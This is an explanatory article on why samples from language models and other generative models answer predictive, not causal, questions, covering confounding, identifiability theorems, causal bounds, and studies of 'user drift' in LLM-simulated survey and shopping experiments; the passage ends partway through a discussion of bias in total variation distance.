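# When samples from a generative model are mistaken for answers to causal questions

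## Prediction, intervention and counterfactual

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data and can produce new samples from it. The best-known kind is the large language model, the system behind chatbots. Others generate images or artificial patient records. Because language models write convincing accounts of what people say and do, researchers and companies have begun to use them as simulators. They describe a person, add an event such as a price rise, a drug or a conversation with a new chatbot, and have the model write what happens next.

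Someone who samples from a generative model to learn about an event usually wants to know what the event would cause. The sample shows what tends to accompany the event in the training data, which the event may not cause. For example, umbrellas accompany rain without causing it. Statisticians, epidemiologists and economists worked out this distinction long before language models existed, and their vocabulary applies to these models with little change.

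### What a model learns and what a prompt does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, written p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely than "home". To write a longer text, the model draws one token, adds it to the text and draws again.

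Multiplying these next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. This is the chain rule of probability, which works for variables in any order. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of rain and a slippery pavement. A model that predicts the pavement from the rain and one that predicts the rain from the pavement can describe the same records equally well, although slippery pavements do not cause rain. A model can therefore get every probability right without getting the direction of causation right.

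The user fixes part of the data in the prompt, and the model returns a sample conditioned on it. If the model had learned its data perfectly, conditioning on A would give the same results as taking a huge archive of records about people, discarding every record that lacks A, and drawing one from the rest. The prompt only selects among the people in the archive and does not change them.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

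Kaddour and colleagues describe three kinds of question, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". Let A be an action and Y an outcome.

The lowest rung is prediction, which concerns how likely Y is among the cases where A occurred. A conditional sample reflects this probability, P(Y | A). It is the right quantity for a doctor who infers a disease from a symptom, which the doctor can do without thinking that the symptom causes the disease.

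Questions on the middle rung are about what would happen if somebody brought A about. Pearl writes the probability of Y in that case as P(Y | do(A)). Here do(A) is an intervention that sets A from outside, so that A no longer depends on its usual causes, while the rest of the system works as before. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine to show how much the answers on the two rungs can differ. The machine's gauge is normally a good guide to the pressure in the boiler. But if someone breaks the gauge and forces the needle to zero, the pressure stays the same, and the reading no longer gives any information about it.

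Many statisticians prefer a second notation for the middle rung. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the mean difference in outcome if everyone received the treatment rather than the alternative. In do-notation the same quantity is E[Y | do(A = 1)] − E[Y | do(A = 0)]. Only one potential outcome occurs for each person, so nobody can observe an individual effect directly.

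An association compares people who happened to get a treatment with people who didn't, while a causal effect compares the same people with and without the treatment. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with an invented population of 20 relatives of Zeus. Of the 13 who received a heart transplant, 7 died, and of the 7 who did not, 3 died, so the transplant looks dangerous. But 10 would have died whether all 20 had received a transplant or none had. Such a pattern would arise if surgeons gave the hearts to the sickest patients. An association can even point in the opposite direction from the causal effect. In another of their examples, aspirin halves the risk of death, but the people who take it die one and a half times as often as those who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients at high risk.

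The top rung, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened to this same case had A been different, given what did happen. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference: A Tale of Three Frameworks*, use a bet to distinguish this from the middle rung, intervention. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have won the $10,000 by calling tails.

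### A coaching app that does nothing

Take an invented app that coaches people to exercise and has no effect on anyone. Half of the population is motivated. Of the motivated, 80% use the app and 70% exercise. Of the rest, 20% use it and 30% exercise. Within each group, users and non-users exercise at the same rate, since the app does nothing. In a population of 1,000 the numbers are these:

| Group | People | Of whom exercise |
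|---|---|---|
| Motivated, uses the app | 400 | 280 |
| Motivated, no app | 100 | 70 |
| Not motivated, uses the app | 100 | 30 |
| Not motivated, no app | 400 | 120 |

Suppose a generative model perfectly learns a set of records of app use and exercise that don't include who was motivated. If a user fixes "uses the app" and samples, 62% of the samples show exercise, because 310 of the 500 app users exercise. If the user fixes "does not use the app", the figure is 38%, or 190 out of 500. The app therefore appears to increase exercise by 24 percentage points, even though it has no effect.

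Writing M for motivated shows where the 24 points come from. Among app users the motivated are over-represented:

P(M | A) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

The rate of exercise among users is then an average over the two groups with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and among non-users the weights swap:

P(Y | A) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(Y | no A) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

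An intervention gives the app to everyone. Receiving it makes nobody more motivated, so the motivated remain half of the population:

P(Y | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50

Taking the app away from everyone leaves the weights and the two rates unchanged, so 50% of people again exercise and the average treatment effect is zero.

Motivation is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If someone had recorded it, an analyst could get the 50% from the observed data without running any experiment, by using the formula

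P(Y | do(A)) = Σₘ P(m) P(Y | A, m)

The formula averages the rates of exercise among app users at each level of motivation (280/400 and 30/100), weighting each rate by that level's share of the whole population rather than its share among users. This is called back-door adjustment. The name comes from diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. Besides any direct route from the app to exercise, the diagram for this example has a route that enters the app "by the back door", app ← motivation → exercise. Holding motivation fixed closes that route.

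According to Wang and colleagues, the formula requires that the adjustment variables block every back-door route and that the treatment affect none of them. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated people, because otherwise it lacks a rate to average. When these conditions hold, the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. The records without a motivation column don't meet the conditions, and they fit a useful app just as well as a useless one.

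Observational and interventional sampling differ in only one step. *Combining Interventional and Observational Data Using Causal Reductions* (2021) describes a model with an explicit hidden variable, from which a user can draw both kinds of sample. The program works out the hidden variable from the treatment for an observational sample, but draws it independently of the treatment for an interventional one. In the app example, a simulated user is motivated 80% of the time under the first procedure and 50% under the second. A chatbot doesn't let its user choose between the two procedures.

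The counterfactual question has yet another answer. The probability that a user who exercised would also have exercised without the app is 100%, because the app affects no one. Samples of non-users would have suggested 38%, and the exercise rate with the app taken away from everybody would have suggested 50%. The 100% depends on knowing that the app has no effect on any individual. If the app instead led some people in each group to exercise and discouraged an equal number, the whole table would be unchanged, but the probability would be below 100%.

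### The same pattern at a university

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Illinois that was in effect a real version of this example. The researchers offered a wellness programme to a random selection from nearly 5,000 employees. They also analysed the invited group as if there had been no randomisation, comparing those who took part with those who didn't.

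The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, compares the two sets of first-year results. Participants went to the campus gym 7.4 times a year and non-participants 3.8 times. In the randomised comparison, the invited employees went 5.8 times and the control group 5.9. The randomised comparison measures the effect of an invitation, which would understate the effect of taking part because some invited employees declined, but this can't explain the gap. More than half of those invited took part, so if the programme had added 3.6 visits for each of them, the invited group would have averaged about two more visits than the control group. Jones and colleagues found that participants already had healthier habits and lower medical spending in the year before the programme began.

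The differences in the observational analysis remained after the researchers controlled for sex, age, race, salary and type of post, and then let a machine-learning method choose controls from a longer list that included past health, smoking and earlier exercise. The recorded variables did not capture well enough whatever set participants apart, which is the usual worry when back-door adjustment is used on real data. NBER's *Illinois Workplace Wellness* results page reports that the programme led to a lasting rise in health screening, but had no significant effect on medical spending, other health behaviours or productivity after more than two years.

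A generative model fitted to the participation records would reproduce the 7.4 and the 3.8, and it would describe those employees correctly.

### Why typing an action looks like performing it

Early proposals for simulated respondents had modest aims. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, thousands of short backstories based on real participants in US surveys, and compared its answers with theirs. They called the result "silicon samples" and recommended it for exploring hypotheses before paying for a study with people. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed *Homo silicus* as a counterpart to the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. They think its most obvious use is piloting experiments cheaply, and they say the results still need to be confirmed in real people.

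Much of what Argyle and colleagues tested is prediction, the lowest rung, such as how people with a given background vote. Conditioning is the right operation for that question, but it is still unclear how accurately a model does it. Accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the set-up. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examined one of Argyle and colleagues' three studies under different reasonable settings, and the correlation between the simulated and the human pattern of associations ranged from .23 to .84. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) still describes the evidence on fidelity as mixed. Better fidelity would be useful, but it would not have helped with the coaching app, where the model's fidelity was already perfect.

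Horton and colleagues' experiments are about the effects of interventions. In one, a shop raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $16, $20, $40 or $100 after a storm, and simulated respondents judge whether the rise is fair. In another, applicants for a dishwashing job suddenly face a minimum wage. Nothing on the screen marks the move from prediction to intervention. To the person typing, "You are a 30-year-old man" feels like describing someone, while "You have started using a coaching app" feels like doing something to them. But both go into the same text box, and the model conditions on both in the same way.

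The rest of the procedure strengthens the impression of a real experiment. The experimenter can run both versions of the prompt on an identical persona, assign them at random and repeat this thousands of times. Random assignment works in a trial with people because it determines who gets the app, which breaks the link between motivation and use. In a simulation it determines only which prompt is sent, so the link between motivation and use in the training data remains.

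Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) say in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the set-up resembles a controlled comparison only "superficially", and they attribute the problem to the order in which information enters the text. In life, a person's traits come first, then the treatment, then the outcome. In a simulation, the experimenter specifies a few traits and the treatment, and the model fills in the remaining traits to fit both. The treatment can therefore affect traits that a real person would have had before it. For example, Gui and Toubia (2025) report in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that raising a product's price in the prompt also raised the price the simulated shopper had supposedly paid last time.

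Some researchers use notation that equates prompting with acting. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026), which studies how mathematical concepts help a model solve problems, defines do(c = 1) as the prompt "Assume mastery of c". The paper acknowledges that answers under this prompt may differ from answers under an ideal intervention, and its central assumption is a bound on that difference. Most people who type an action into a chat window make a stronger assumption without noticing, whereas the paper states its assumption explicitly.

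The stronger assumption is sometimes true. P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) are equal if the training records came from a randomised trial. They are also equal when no hidden confounder connects the action with the outcome, and *Shaking the foundations* (2021) notes that conditioning on actions does no harm in that case. If the coaching app's records had included motivation, a prompt describing a motivated person would have returned 70% exercising both with and without the app.

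## Why a perfect model of observed data can give the wrong effect

Without a motivation column, the coaching-app records fit both an app that does nothing and an app that works. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that such ambiguity is normal. Roughly, its causal hierarchy theorem is that data from one rung of Pearl's ladder almost never determine all the answers on a higher rung. Someone could know every observational probability exactly and still be unable to work out what an intervention would do.

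### Two worlds with the same records

In a second hypothetical world, also with 1,000 people, a coin flip decides who gets the app. The app works in this world, where 62% of people exercise if they have it and 38% if they don't.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| What determines app use | Mostly motivation | A coin flip |
| Use the app and exercise | 310 | 310 |
| Use the app, don't exercise | 190 | 190 |
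| No app, exercise | 190 | 190 |
| No app, don't exercise | 310 | 310 |
| Would exercise if everyone had the app | 50% | 62% |
| Would exercise if nobody had it | 50% | 38% |
| Average treatment effect | 0 | 24 points |

The joint distribution of app use and exercise is the same in both worlds, so any set of records is equally likely in either, and a million more records would not help tell the worlds apart. A larger model or longer training wouldn't help either, because training only rewards a model for giving high probability to the records. The lowest average loss (the error that training reduces) is about 1.96 bits per record in both worlds. A model that reaches it has learned the four shares in the table, which are equally compatible with an effect of 0 and an effect of 24 points.

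Collecting more rows can't show which of the two worlds produced the data, but adding a column might. If the data included motivation, it would show that 80% of app users were motivated in the first world and 50% in the second. Even then, some other unrecorded variable could cause the same problem.

Finding no association is no more reliable a guide to a treatment's effect than finding a strong one. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that half of all patients take, with a 50% recovery rate among both those who take it and those who don't. These data fit a world where the treatment does nothing. They also fit a world where a quarter of all patients never take the treatment but would recover only if they did, and treating everyone would raise recovery from 50% to 75%.

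### The theorem and its "almost"

The precise theorem is about structural causal models. Such a model consists of hidden background factors with a probability distribution, a list of recorded variables, and a function for each recorded variable that computes its value from the background factors and the other recorded variables. In the coaching-app example, motivation and luck are background factors, one function computes app use, and another computes exercise. An intervention replaces the function for app use with a constant and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. We can therefore use a fully specified model to answer questions on all three rungs.

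Suppose one such model is the truth. A higher rung "collapses" to a lower one if every model with the same recorded variables that agrees with the truth about the whole lower rung also agrees with it about the whole higher rung. Any model that fit the lower rung would then give correct answers on the higher one. By the theorem, the structural causal models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero. The theorem covers models without causal loops whose recorded variables take finitely many values.

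The measure is Lebesgue measure, which extends length, area and volume to any number of dimensions. The proof groups models that agree on all three rungs and represents each group as a point whose coordinates lie between 0 and 1. The points for models with a collapse have zero total volume, just as a line has zero area in a square. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over this space therefore has zero probability of a collapse.

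Bareinboim and colleagues prove that observational data never determine the effects of every intervention. Whatever the true model is, another model matches all its observational probabilities but gives a different effect for some intervention. When the recorded variables are associated, the proof constructs the second model by having a single hidden factor produce all of them, so that none affects any other. Even a complete set of experimental results usually doesn't determine every individual counterfactual. There are exceptions, such as when X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X. Real mechanisms aren't drawn at random, so real cases might often be exceptions too, but *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that no experiment can verify an assumption strong enough to settle every individual counterfactual.

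Causal inference is still possible under certain assumptions, and much of the same work as the theorem is about those assumptions. A language model could also learn an effect from the reports of experiments in its training text.

It is generous to assume that a model knows the observational probabilities perfectly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, May 2025) compared several language models' answers with ten large US data sets on subjects such as health, work and spending. The best model fell 83 points short of the optimal score. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also point out that correct causal assumptions don't determine an effect if the probabilities are wrong, so a simulation needs both.

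### How far the records narrow the effect

The records do rule out some effects. The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how to calculate which ones, and *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) goes through the derivation. Half of the population already uses the app, and 62% of those people exercise. Let q be the share of current non-users who would exercise if they had the app. Then

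P(Y | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × q

Nobody has observed q, but it has to lie between 0 and 1. The result therefore lies between 0.31 and 0.81. Similarly, let r be the share of current users who would exercise without the app:

P(Y | do(no A)) = 0.5 × 0.38 + 0.5 × r

This lies between 0.19 and 0.69. The smallest possible effect is 0.31 − 0.69 = −0.38, and the largest is 0.81 − 0.19 = +0.62.

Both extremes are possible. If the effect is +0.62, the 310 users who exercise do so only because of the app, and the app would also get the 310 non-users who don't exercise to do so. If the effect is −0.38, the app prevents 190 of its users from exercising and would also prevent the 190 non-users who currently exercise from doing so.

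Without any data, the effect could be anything from −1 to +1, so the records have cut the range in half. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) notes that the interval always has width 1 and always contains zero. Observational records of a treatment and an outcome therefore can't show, without further assumptions, that the treatment has any average effect.

People often call these bounds assumption-free, which is nearly right. But they require what *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) calls consistency, meaning that people who chose the app had the same outcome they would have had if someone had given it to them. The outcome must also have a lowest and a highest possible value. A yes-or-no outcome always does, but for something like medical spending the analyst has to specify a maximum. *Finite Population Identification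 and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) treats this as a substantive assumption.

Two fairly weak assumptions can narrow the range a lot. If the app never stops anyone from exercising, the effect can't be below zero. If current users would also be at least as likely to exercise as non-users, whether both groups had the app or neither did, then at most 62% of non-users would exercise with it and at least 38% of users would exercise without it. The effect then lies between 0 and 24 points, so the difference between the two sets of samples, which looked like an estimate of the effect, is only its upper limit.

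### Neural networks that can represent any mechanism

Even a very flexible neural network may not discover the mechanism behind its data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies neural causal models, the kind of network with the best chance of doing so. These models contain one network for each recorded variable. Each network takes in the variable's direct causes and some random numbers, which stand for the background factors. Two networks share a random number if their variables may have a hidden common cause.

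Xia and colleagues prove that for every structural causal model there is a neural causal model that matches it on all three rungs. They also prove that fitting one to observational data almost never determines the answers on the higher rungs. Incorrect networks can have the same loss as the correct one, so minimizing the loss does not favor the correct network.

Researchers can exclude many of the incorrect networks by supplying a causal diagram, but even the correct diagram is sometimes not enough to determine the effect. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a treatment affects an outcome and a hidden factor affects both. Two worlds have this same diagram and identical observational probabilities, but if everyone received the treatment, the outcome would occur in 62.5% of cases in one world and 25% in the other.

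To find out whether a diagram is enough to identify an effect, Xia and colleagues look for two models that fit the data equally well but give different effects. They train two copies of a neural causal model on the same data, both with the diagram's structure. The training also rewards one copy for making the effect as large as possible and the other for making it as small as possible. This reward fades so that fitting the data matters most at the end. If both copies fit perfectly but still give different effects, the effect is not identifiable. If the largest and smallest values are the same, every other model that fits must give that value too, and it is the true effect. For the coaching app, with a diagram that allows for hidden motivation, a perfect search would end with one model giving an effect of −0.38 and the other +0.62.

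The researchers tested this on simulated data from eight diagrams, four with an identifiable effect and four without. The gap between the two copies shrank towards zero when the effect was identifiable and stayed wide when it wasn't. For the diagram that matches the coaching app, the procedure was right every time. Its mathematical guarantee assumes perfect training. In practice, the researchers had to choose how small a gap counts as zero. The guarantee also assumes that the diagram is correct, which the procedure doesn't check.

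Xia and colleagues also trained an ordinary generative model on the four identifiable cases and treated its conditional probabilities as effects. The model fitted the data better as the number of records rose from a thousand to a million, but its effect estimates were still wrong in three of the four cases. Some error was inevitable in those three, because the researchers had set them up so that association and effect differed by at least five points. In the fourth, P(Y | A) and P(Y | do(A)) happened to be equal. The result still confirms that a better fit doesn't remove the error.

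### What makes an effect identifiable

The most common approach is to measure the confounders. Bareinboim and colleagues give an invented example in which a single column makes all the difference. Of the patients who take a certain drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet only 25% would survive if everyone took it, and 40% if nobody did. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. The drug helps them, but nobody else who takes it survives. Only resistant patients develop hypertension, and doctors prescribe the drug mainly to patients with hypertension. If the records include hypertension, back-door adjustment gives the right answer. About 24% of patients have it and all of them survive on the drug, while only 1.6% of the others do:

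P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25

Adjustment usually fails because a back-door route runs through a confounder that nobody recorded, as in the Illinois wellness study.

Sometimes a researcher can leave the confounder unmeasured and measure how the treatment works instead. Say the coaching app can affect exercise only by getting people to write a weekly plan. Among users, 60% write one, and 70% of the planners exercise, compared with 50% of the other users. Among non-users, 20% write a plan, and the rates are 54% and 34%. These figures reproduce the overall 62% and 38%. Planning goes with 20 points more exercise within each group, and the app goes with 40 points more planning, so the app's effect is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 points. This is front-door adjustment. In general, with Z for the intermediate step and a′ running over both use and non-use,

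P(Y | do(A)) = Σ_z P(z | A) Σ_a′ P(Y | z, a′) P(a′)

The formula is correct if the app affects exercise only through planning, if no hidden factor influences both app use and planning, and if nothing hidden links planning to exercise once app use is held fixed. The second condition is the most likely to fail here, since motivated people probably write more plans whether or not they have an app.

An instrument is something that changes who gets the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the maker of the app from earlier, which does nothing, offers a free month to a random half of the population. The offer raises use from 35% to 65%, and 50% of people in each half exercise. In the half with the offer, 38.5% of people use the app and exercise, and 35% don't use it, so between 38.5% and 73.5% would exercise if everyone used the app. In the half without the offer, 26.5%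 exercise without the app and 35% use it, so between 26.5% and 61.5% would exercise if nobody used it. The effect therefore lies between −23 and +47 points. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives the general formula, which takes the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across the values of the instrument.

That range is narrower than before, but it still isn't a single number. To get one, analysts divide the difference in exercise between the halves by the difference in app use, which gives 0 / 0.30 = 0. If the offer stops nobody from using the app, this ratio is the average effect among the people the offer persuades to use it. It is the effect for the whole population only if those people respond like everyone else on average. Instruments often fail because they affect the outcome directly. For example, the free month might come with reminder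 emails that get people exercising even if they never open the app.

Randomising the treatment itself is simpler because it removes confounding. Trials can still give a wrong estimate when participants ignore their assignment or drop out for reasons connected with the outcome, and the effect may differ in a population unlike the one in the trial.

A generative model can also lose the benefit of a randomised trial if its training data mixes trial records with others. Suppose half of the records come from a trial of the useless app and half from everyday life, with nothing to mark which is which. Among app users, 50% exercise in the trial and 62% in everyday life, so 56% of the model's samples show exercise. For non-users the figure is 44%. Comparing the two groups gives an apparent effect of 12 points, although the true effect is zero.

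Labels would solve this problem, and they make it possible to combine regimes, which are sets of records that arose under different known conditions. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the search for two disagreeing models to any mixture of observational and experimental data. Pearl's do-calculus does the same job by hand, using three rules for when a diagram allows someone to drop an observation, drop an intervention, or exchange one for the other. If the diagram and the available distributions determine the effect, some sequence of these rules leads to a formula for it. With either method, the researcher has to know what each experiment changed and be confident that the other mechanisms stayed the same. That confidence is misplaced if, for example, the people in a trial also got extra attention from its staff.

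### Treatments that nobody received

Overlap is the condition that every group contains both treated and untreated people. Bareinboim and colleagues build this into their definition of identifiability by requiring every combination of recorded values to have a probability above zero. An analyst with a table of data would notice an empty cell. A language model's output doesn't reveal such gaps, because the model assigns probabilities to the next token after any text and writes just as fluently about a patient unlike anyone who took the drug.

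If doctors in the drug example instead prescribed the drug only to patients with hypertension, everyone on the drug in the records would survive. A model trained on those records and prompted about a patient with normal blood pressure who takes the drug could easily describe a recovery, because the records contain no deaths among people taking it. About 98% of such patients would actually die.

The problem is milder for rare treatments. According to *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026), the assumption-free range for the outcome under a treatment is as wide as the share of people who did not receive it. In one of its examples, with four possible treatments, about 14% of cases received the one in question, and the range runs from 0.02 to 0.88. For a treatment that nobody received, the range runs from 0 to 1, as it does when someone simulates customers for a product not yet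 on sale or voters under an untried policy. The answer then depends entirely on assuming that the new treatment works like some older one in the data.

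## How a treatment in the prompt changes who is simulated

When a language model plays a customer or a patient, it gives that person unstated traits that fit both the stated persona and the treatment described in the prompt. Lin and colleagues use the term "user drift" for a change in these traits caused by the treatment.

Their example compares two health-coaching chatbots. The prompt introduces the simulated user as a 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses his exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the other talks about physical activity more generally. To keep the technical conversation coherent, the model might simulate a serious athlete, while in the other conversation it might simulate a less active man. If the less active man reports being more satisfied, the second chatbot may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

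### Two averages over different people

Let L be the traits stated in the prompt, X the person's full set of traits, A the treatment and Y the outcome. For people who fit the description L, a randomised trial of treatment a measures

E[Y(a) | L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | L) dX

A simulation that has learned its observational data perfectly gives

E[Y | A = a, L] = ∫ E[Y | A = a, X, L] P(X | A = a, L) dX

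Each integral is an average over all the kinds of people who fit the description. The first factor is how a given kind of person responds to the treatment, and it is the same in both formulas as long as X includes every trait that influences both treatment and outcome. Only the second factor, the weight on each kind of person, differs. In the trial, it is P(X | L), the mix of people who fit the description, which is the same in both arms. In the simulation, it is P(X | A = a, L), the mix among those who also received treatment a. With the coaching app, motivated people would make up half of each arm in a trial, but 80% of one arm and 20% of the other in the simulation.

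Lin and colleagues also show how to separate drift from the real effect. Suppose the app works slightly, raising the share of motivated people who exercise from 70% to 80% and doing nothing for anyone else. Since half of the population is motivated, the average treatment effect is 5 percentage points. In the simulation, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of people now exercise with the app and still 38% without it, so the apparent effect is 32 points. To find the part due to drift, we keep the treatment the same and change only the mix of people. If both mixes had the app, 70% of the mostly motivated mix and 40% of the other would exercise, a difference of 30 points. If neither had it, the figures would be 62% and 38%, a difference of 24 points. Because half of the population uses the app, we weight the two differences equally, which gives 27 points. Subtracting this from 32 leaves the true effect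 of 5 points.

Drift can also make a drug look less useful than it is, as when a prompt mentions a strong drug and the model then simulates a sicker patient. Drift in traits that don't affect the outcome doesn't distort the result.

### Why random assignment doesn't help

A short persona such as "a 30-year-old man" describes a distribution of people, and the model draws from that distribution only after the treatment is in the text. The treatment can therefore change what kind of person is simulated, even when both arms use the same persona. Assigning the prompts at random can't balance the person's other traits across the arms, because those traits aren't set until after the treatment is assigned. Repeating the comparison thousands of times makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

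The simulation is still a randomised experiment on the model, and it correctly measures how changing the prompt changes the output. The error is reading that result as the effect of the treatment on a person.

Gui and Toubia trace part of the problem to blinding, which is good practice in research with people. Researchers usually don't tell participants how a study is designed, so that they don't act as they think the researcher wants. Showing a blinded shopper a different price doesn't change who the shopper is. But a model given only a price also has to generate the shop and the shopper, and the price affects both. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research with language models, similarly argues that models respond to experimental prompts as requests for a plausible scenario.

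A prompt stating that a product costs $5 can be read as a question about what a customer would do if somebody set the price to $5, or about what customers do when the price happens to be $5. Gui and Toubia point out that when the two questions have different answers, no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt, however advanced it is. Their proof doesn't determine which question a model will answer. A model could recognise the format of an experiment and answer the first question every time, but whether models do this has to be tested.

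### Simulated shoppers and the price of groceries

Gui and Toubia tested it with 40 packaged products, including Coca-Cola, cat food and toilet paper. They set 11 prices for each product, from zero to twice the regular price, and drew 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for each product at each price. This gave them 22,000 answers for each version of the prompt.

They first had the model fill in blanks about the situation. When the price in the prompt was higher, so were the price the shopper had supposedly paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. Changing a price tag in an experiment would affect none of these. The associations do make sense in ordinary shopping, since a high price often means an expensive shop, where the rival brand costs more too. Another prompt, with blanks for many more details, also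 produced realistic patterns, such as larger grocery budgets in richer households. The model was reproducing the kind of association that its training rewards.

The researchers then asked whether the shopper would buy the product, and put the same question to 1,000 people in the United States, excluding 9 under rules set in advance. Demand among people fell steadily as the price rose, whereas simulated demand rose at first and then fell. The model handled a price of zero poorly, and its training data probably seldom contained one, but the simulated curve still rose and then fell when the researchers left that price out.

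Drift could explain much of this odd curve. If cheap milk is about to expire, a shopper has a reason not to buy it. If an expensive product cost nearly as much last time and its rival is expensive too, the price is less of a deterrent. However, the researchers obtained the filled-in blanks and the purchase decisions from separate prompts, so the results don't show how much of the curve came from drift.

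The comparison with people isn't perfect either. Gui and Toubia acknowledge that each person judged all 40 products at random prices, whereas the model saw one product and one price at a time. The human respondents therefore had a clue about the design that the model lacked, since someone who has just seen free ham and double-priced batteries may well realise that the prices are arbitrary.

Part of the curve may instead come from the model misreading the task. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the simulation with GPT-4o, a more advanced model, and had it reason step by step. The curve again rose and then fell. In its written reasoning, the model treated a price of zero as a probable mistake and declined to buy, which is more a misreading of the task than a change in the simulated shopper.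 This can explain the result at zero, and perhaps suspicion of other very low prices, but not easily the whole rise. The basic prompt also failed to reproduce the human result with 2025 versions of GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, all of which reason before answering. At least in this task, using a more capable model was not enough to get answers to the experimenter's question.

### Questions that the treatment can't affect

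Gui and Toubia could spot the problem because a price cannot change the past. Lin and colleagues turn the same idea into a general test, using what epidemiologists call a negative control outcome. This is a quantity the treatment cannot affect, so a difference in it between arms indicates bias.

A good control must also share the sources of bias that affect the main outcome (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026, *Negative controls and how to use them*). For the coaching app, eye colour would be a poor choice. The app can't change it, but it is unrelated to motivation, so it would look the same in both arms however much motivation drifted. Whether the person played a sport at school would be better, since the app can't change that and motivated people are probably more likely to have played one.

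To measure the difference between arms, Lin and colleagues use the total variation distance. For a control question with possible answers z, it is

TVD = ½ Σ_z |P(z | A = 1, L) − P(z | A = 0, L)|

Suppose the simulated people in one arm are 60% Democrats, 30% Republicans and 10% independents, and those in the other arm are 40%, 45% and 15%. The differences are 20, 15 and 5 points, which add up to 40. Half of that, 20 points or 0.20, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is the smallest share of people in one arm who would have to change their answer to make the arms match. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

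The researchers ran the test on GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 31B, the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, Gemini 3 Flash, and two versions of Qwen3-30B. They took 100 personas from real data sets, each described only by age and sex, and ran 30 trials of each persona in each arm. For Gemini, they used 10 personas and 5 trials to save computing time. They put every question in a separate branch of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

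In the survey setting, the treatment was a leading statement about immigration. One version mentioned national security and the strain on public resources, and the other mentioned immigrants' contribution to the economy. The simulated person then said whether reducing illegal immigration should be a high or low priority for the government. The controls were citizenship, race, party, political ideology and the priority the person gave to five other issues, such as terrorism and climate change.

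In the other setting, the simulated user asked a chatbot to recommend a book or a film. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to discuss a particular title either positively or negatively. After several turns, the user rated how likely they were to read or watch it. The controls were again citizenship, race, party and ideology, plus whether the user had already heard of the title.

Before trying any correction, Lin and colleagues found substantial distances between the arms across models and settings. In the survey, most models drifted by similar amounts, but Gemma 3 4B drifted much more. Drift varied more between models when the user was choosing a book or a film. With films, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B showed very little difference between the arms.

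The researchers suggest that stronger models drift more because they are better at inferring a person from context. In support, they report that GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B were also the worst at repeating the persona's stated traits after the conversation about a book. But the smallest model drifted most in the survey, so the evidence so far doesn't establish a relationship between drift and capability.

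### How much the distances prove

Even without any drift, the measured distance would be above zero. Two batches of answers from the same distribution almost always differ a little, and the formula counts every difference as positive. Mazza and Punzo (2015), in *On the Upward Bias of the Dissimilarity Index and Its Corrections*, prove that an index of residential segregation with the same formula never errs downward on average when people are allocated at random. Lin and colleagues note the bias too. A calculation shows how large it can be. If all answers are equally likely and there is no drift, the expected distances are:

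| Trials in each arm | Two possible answers | Five possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

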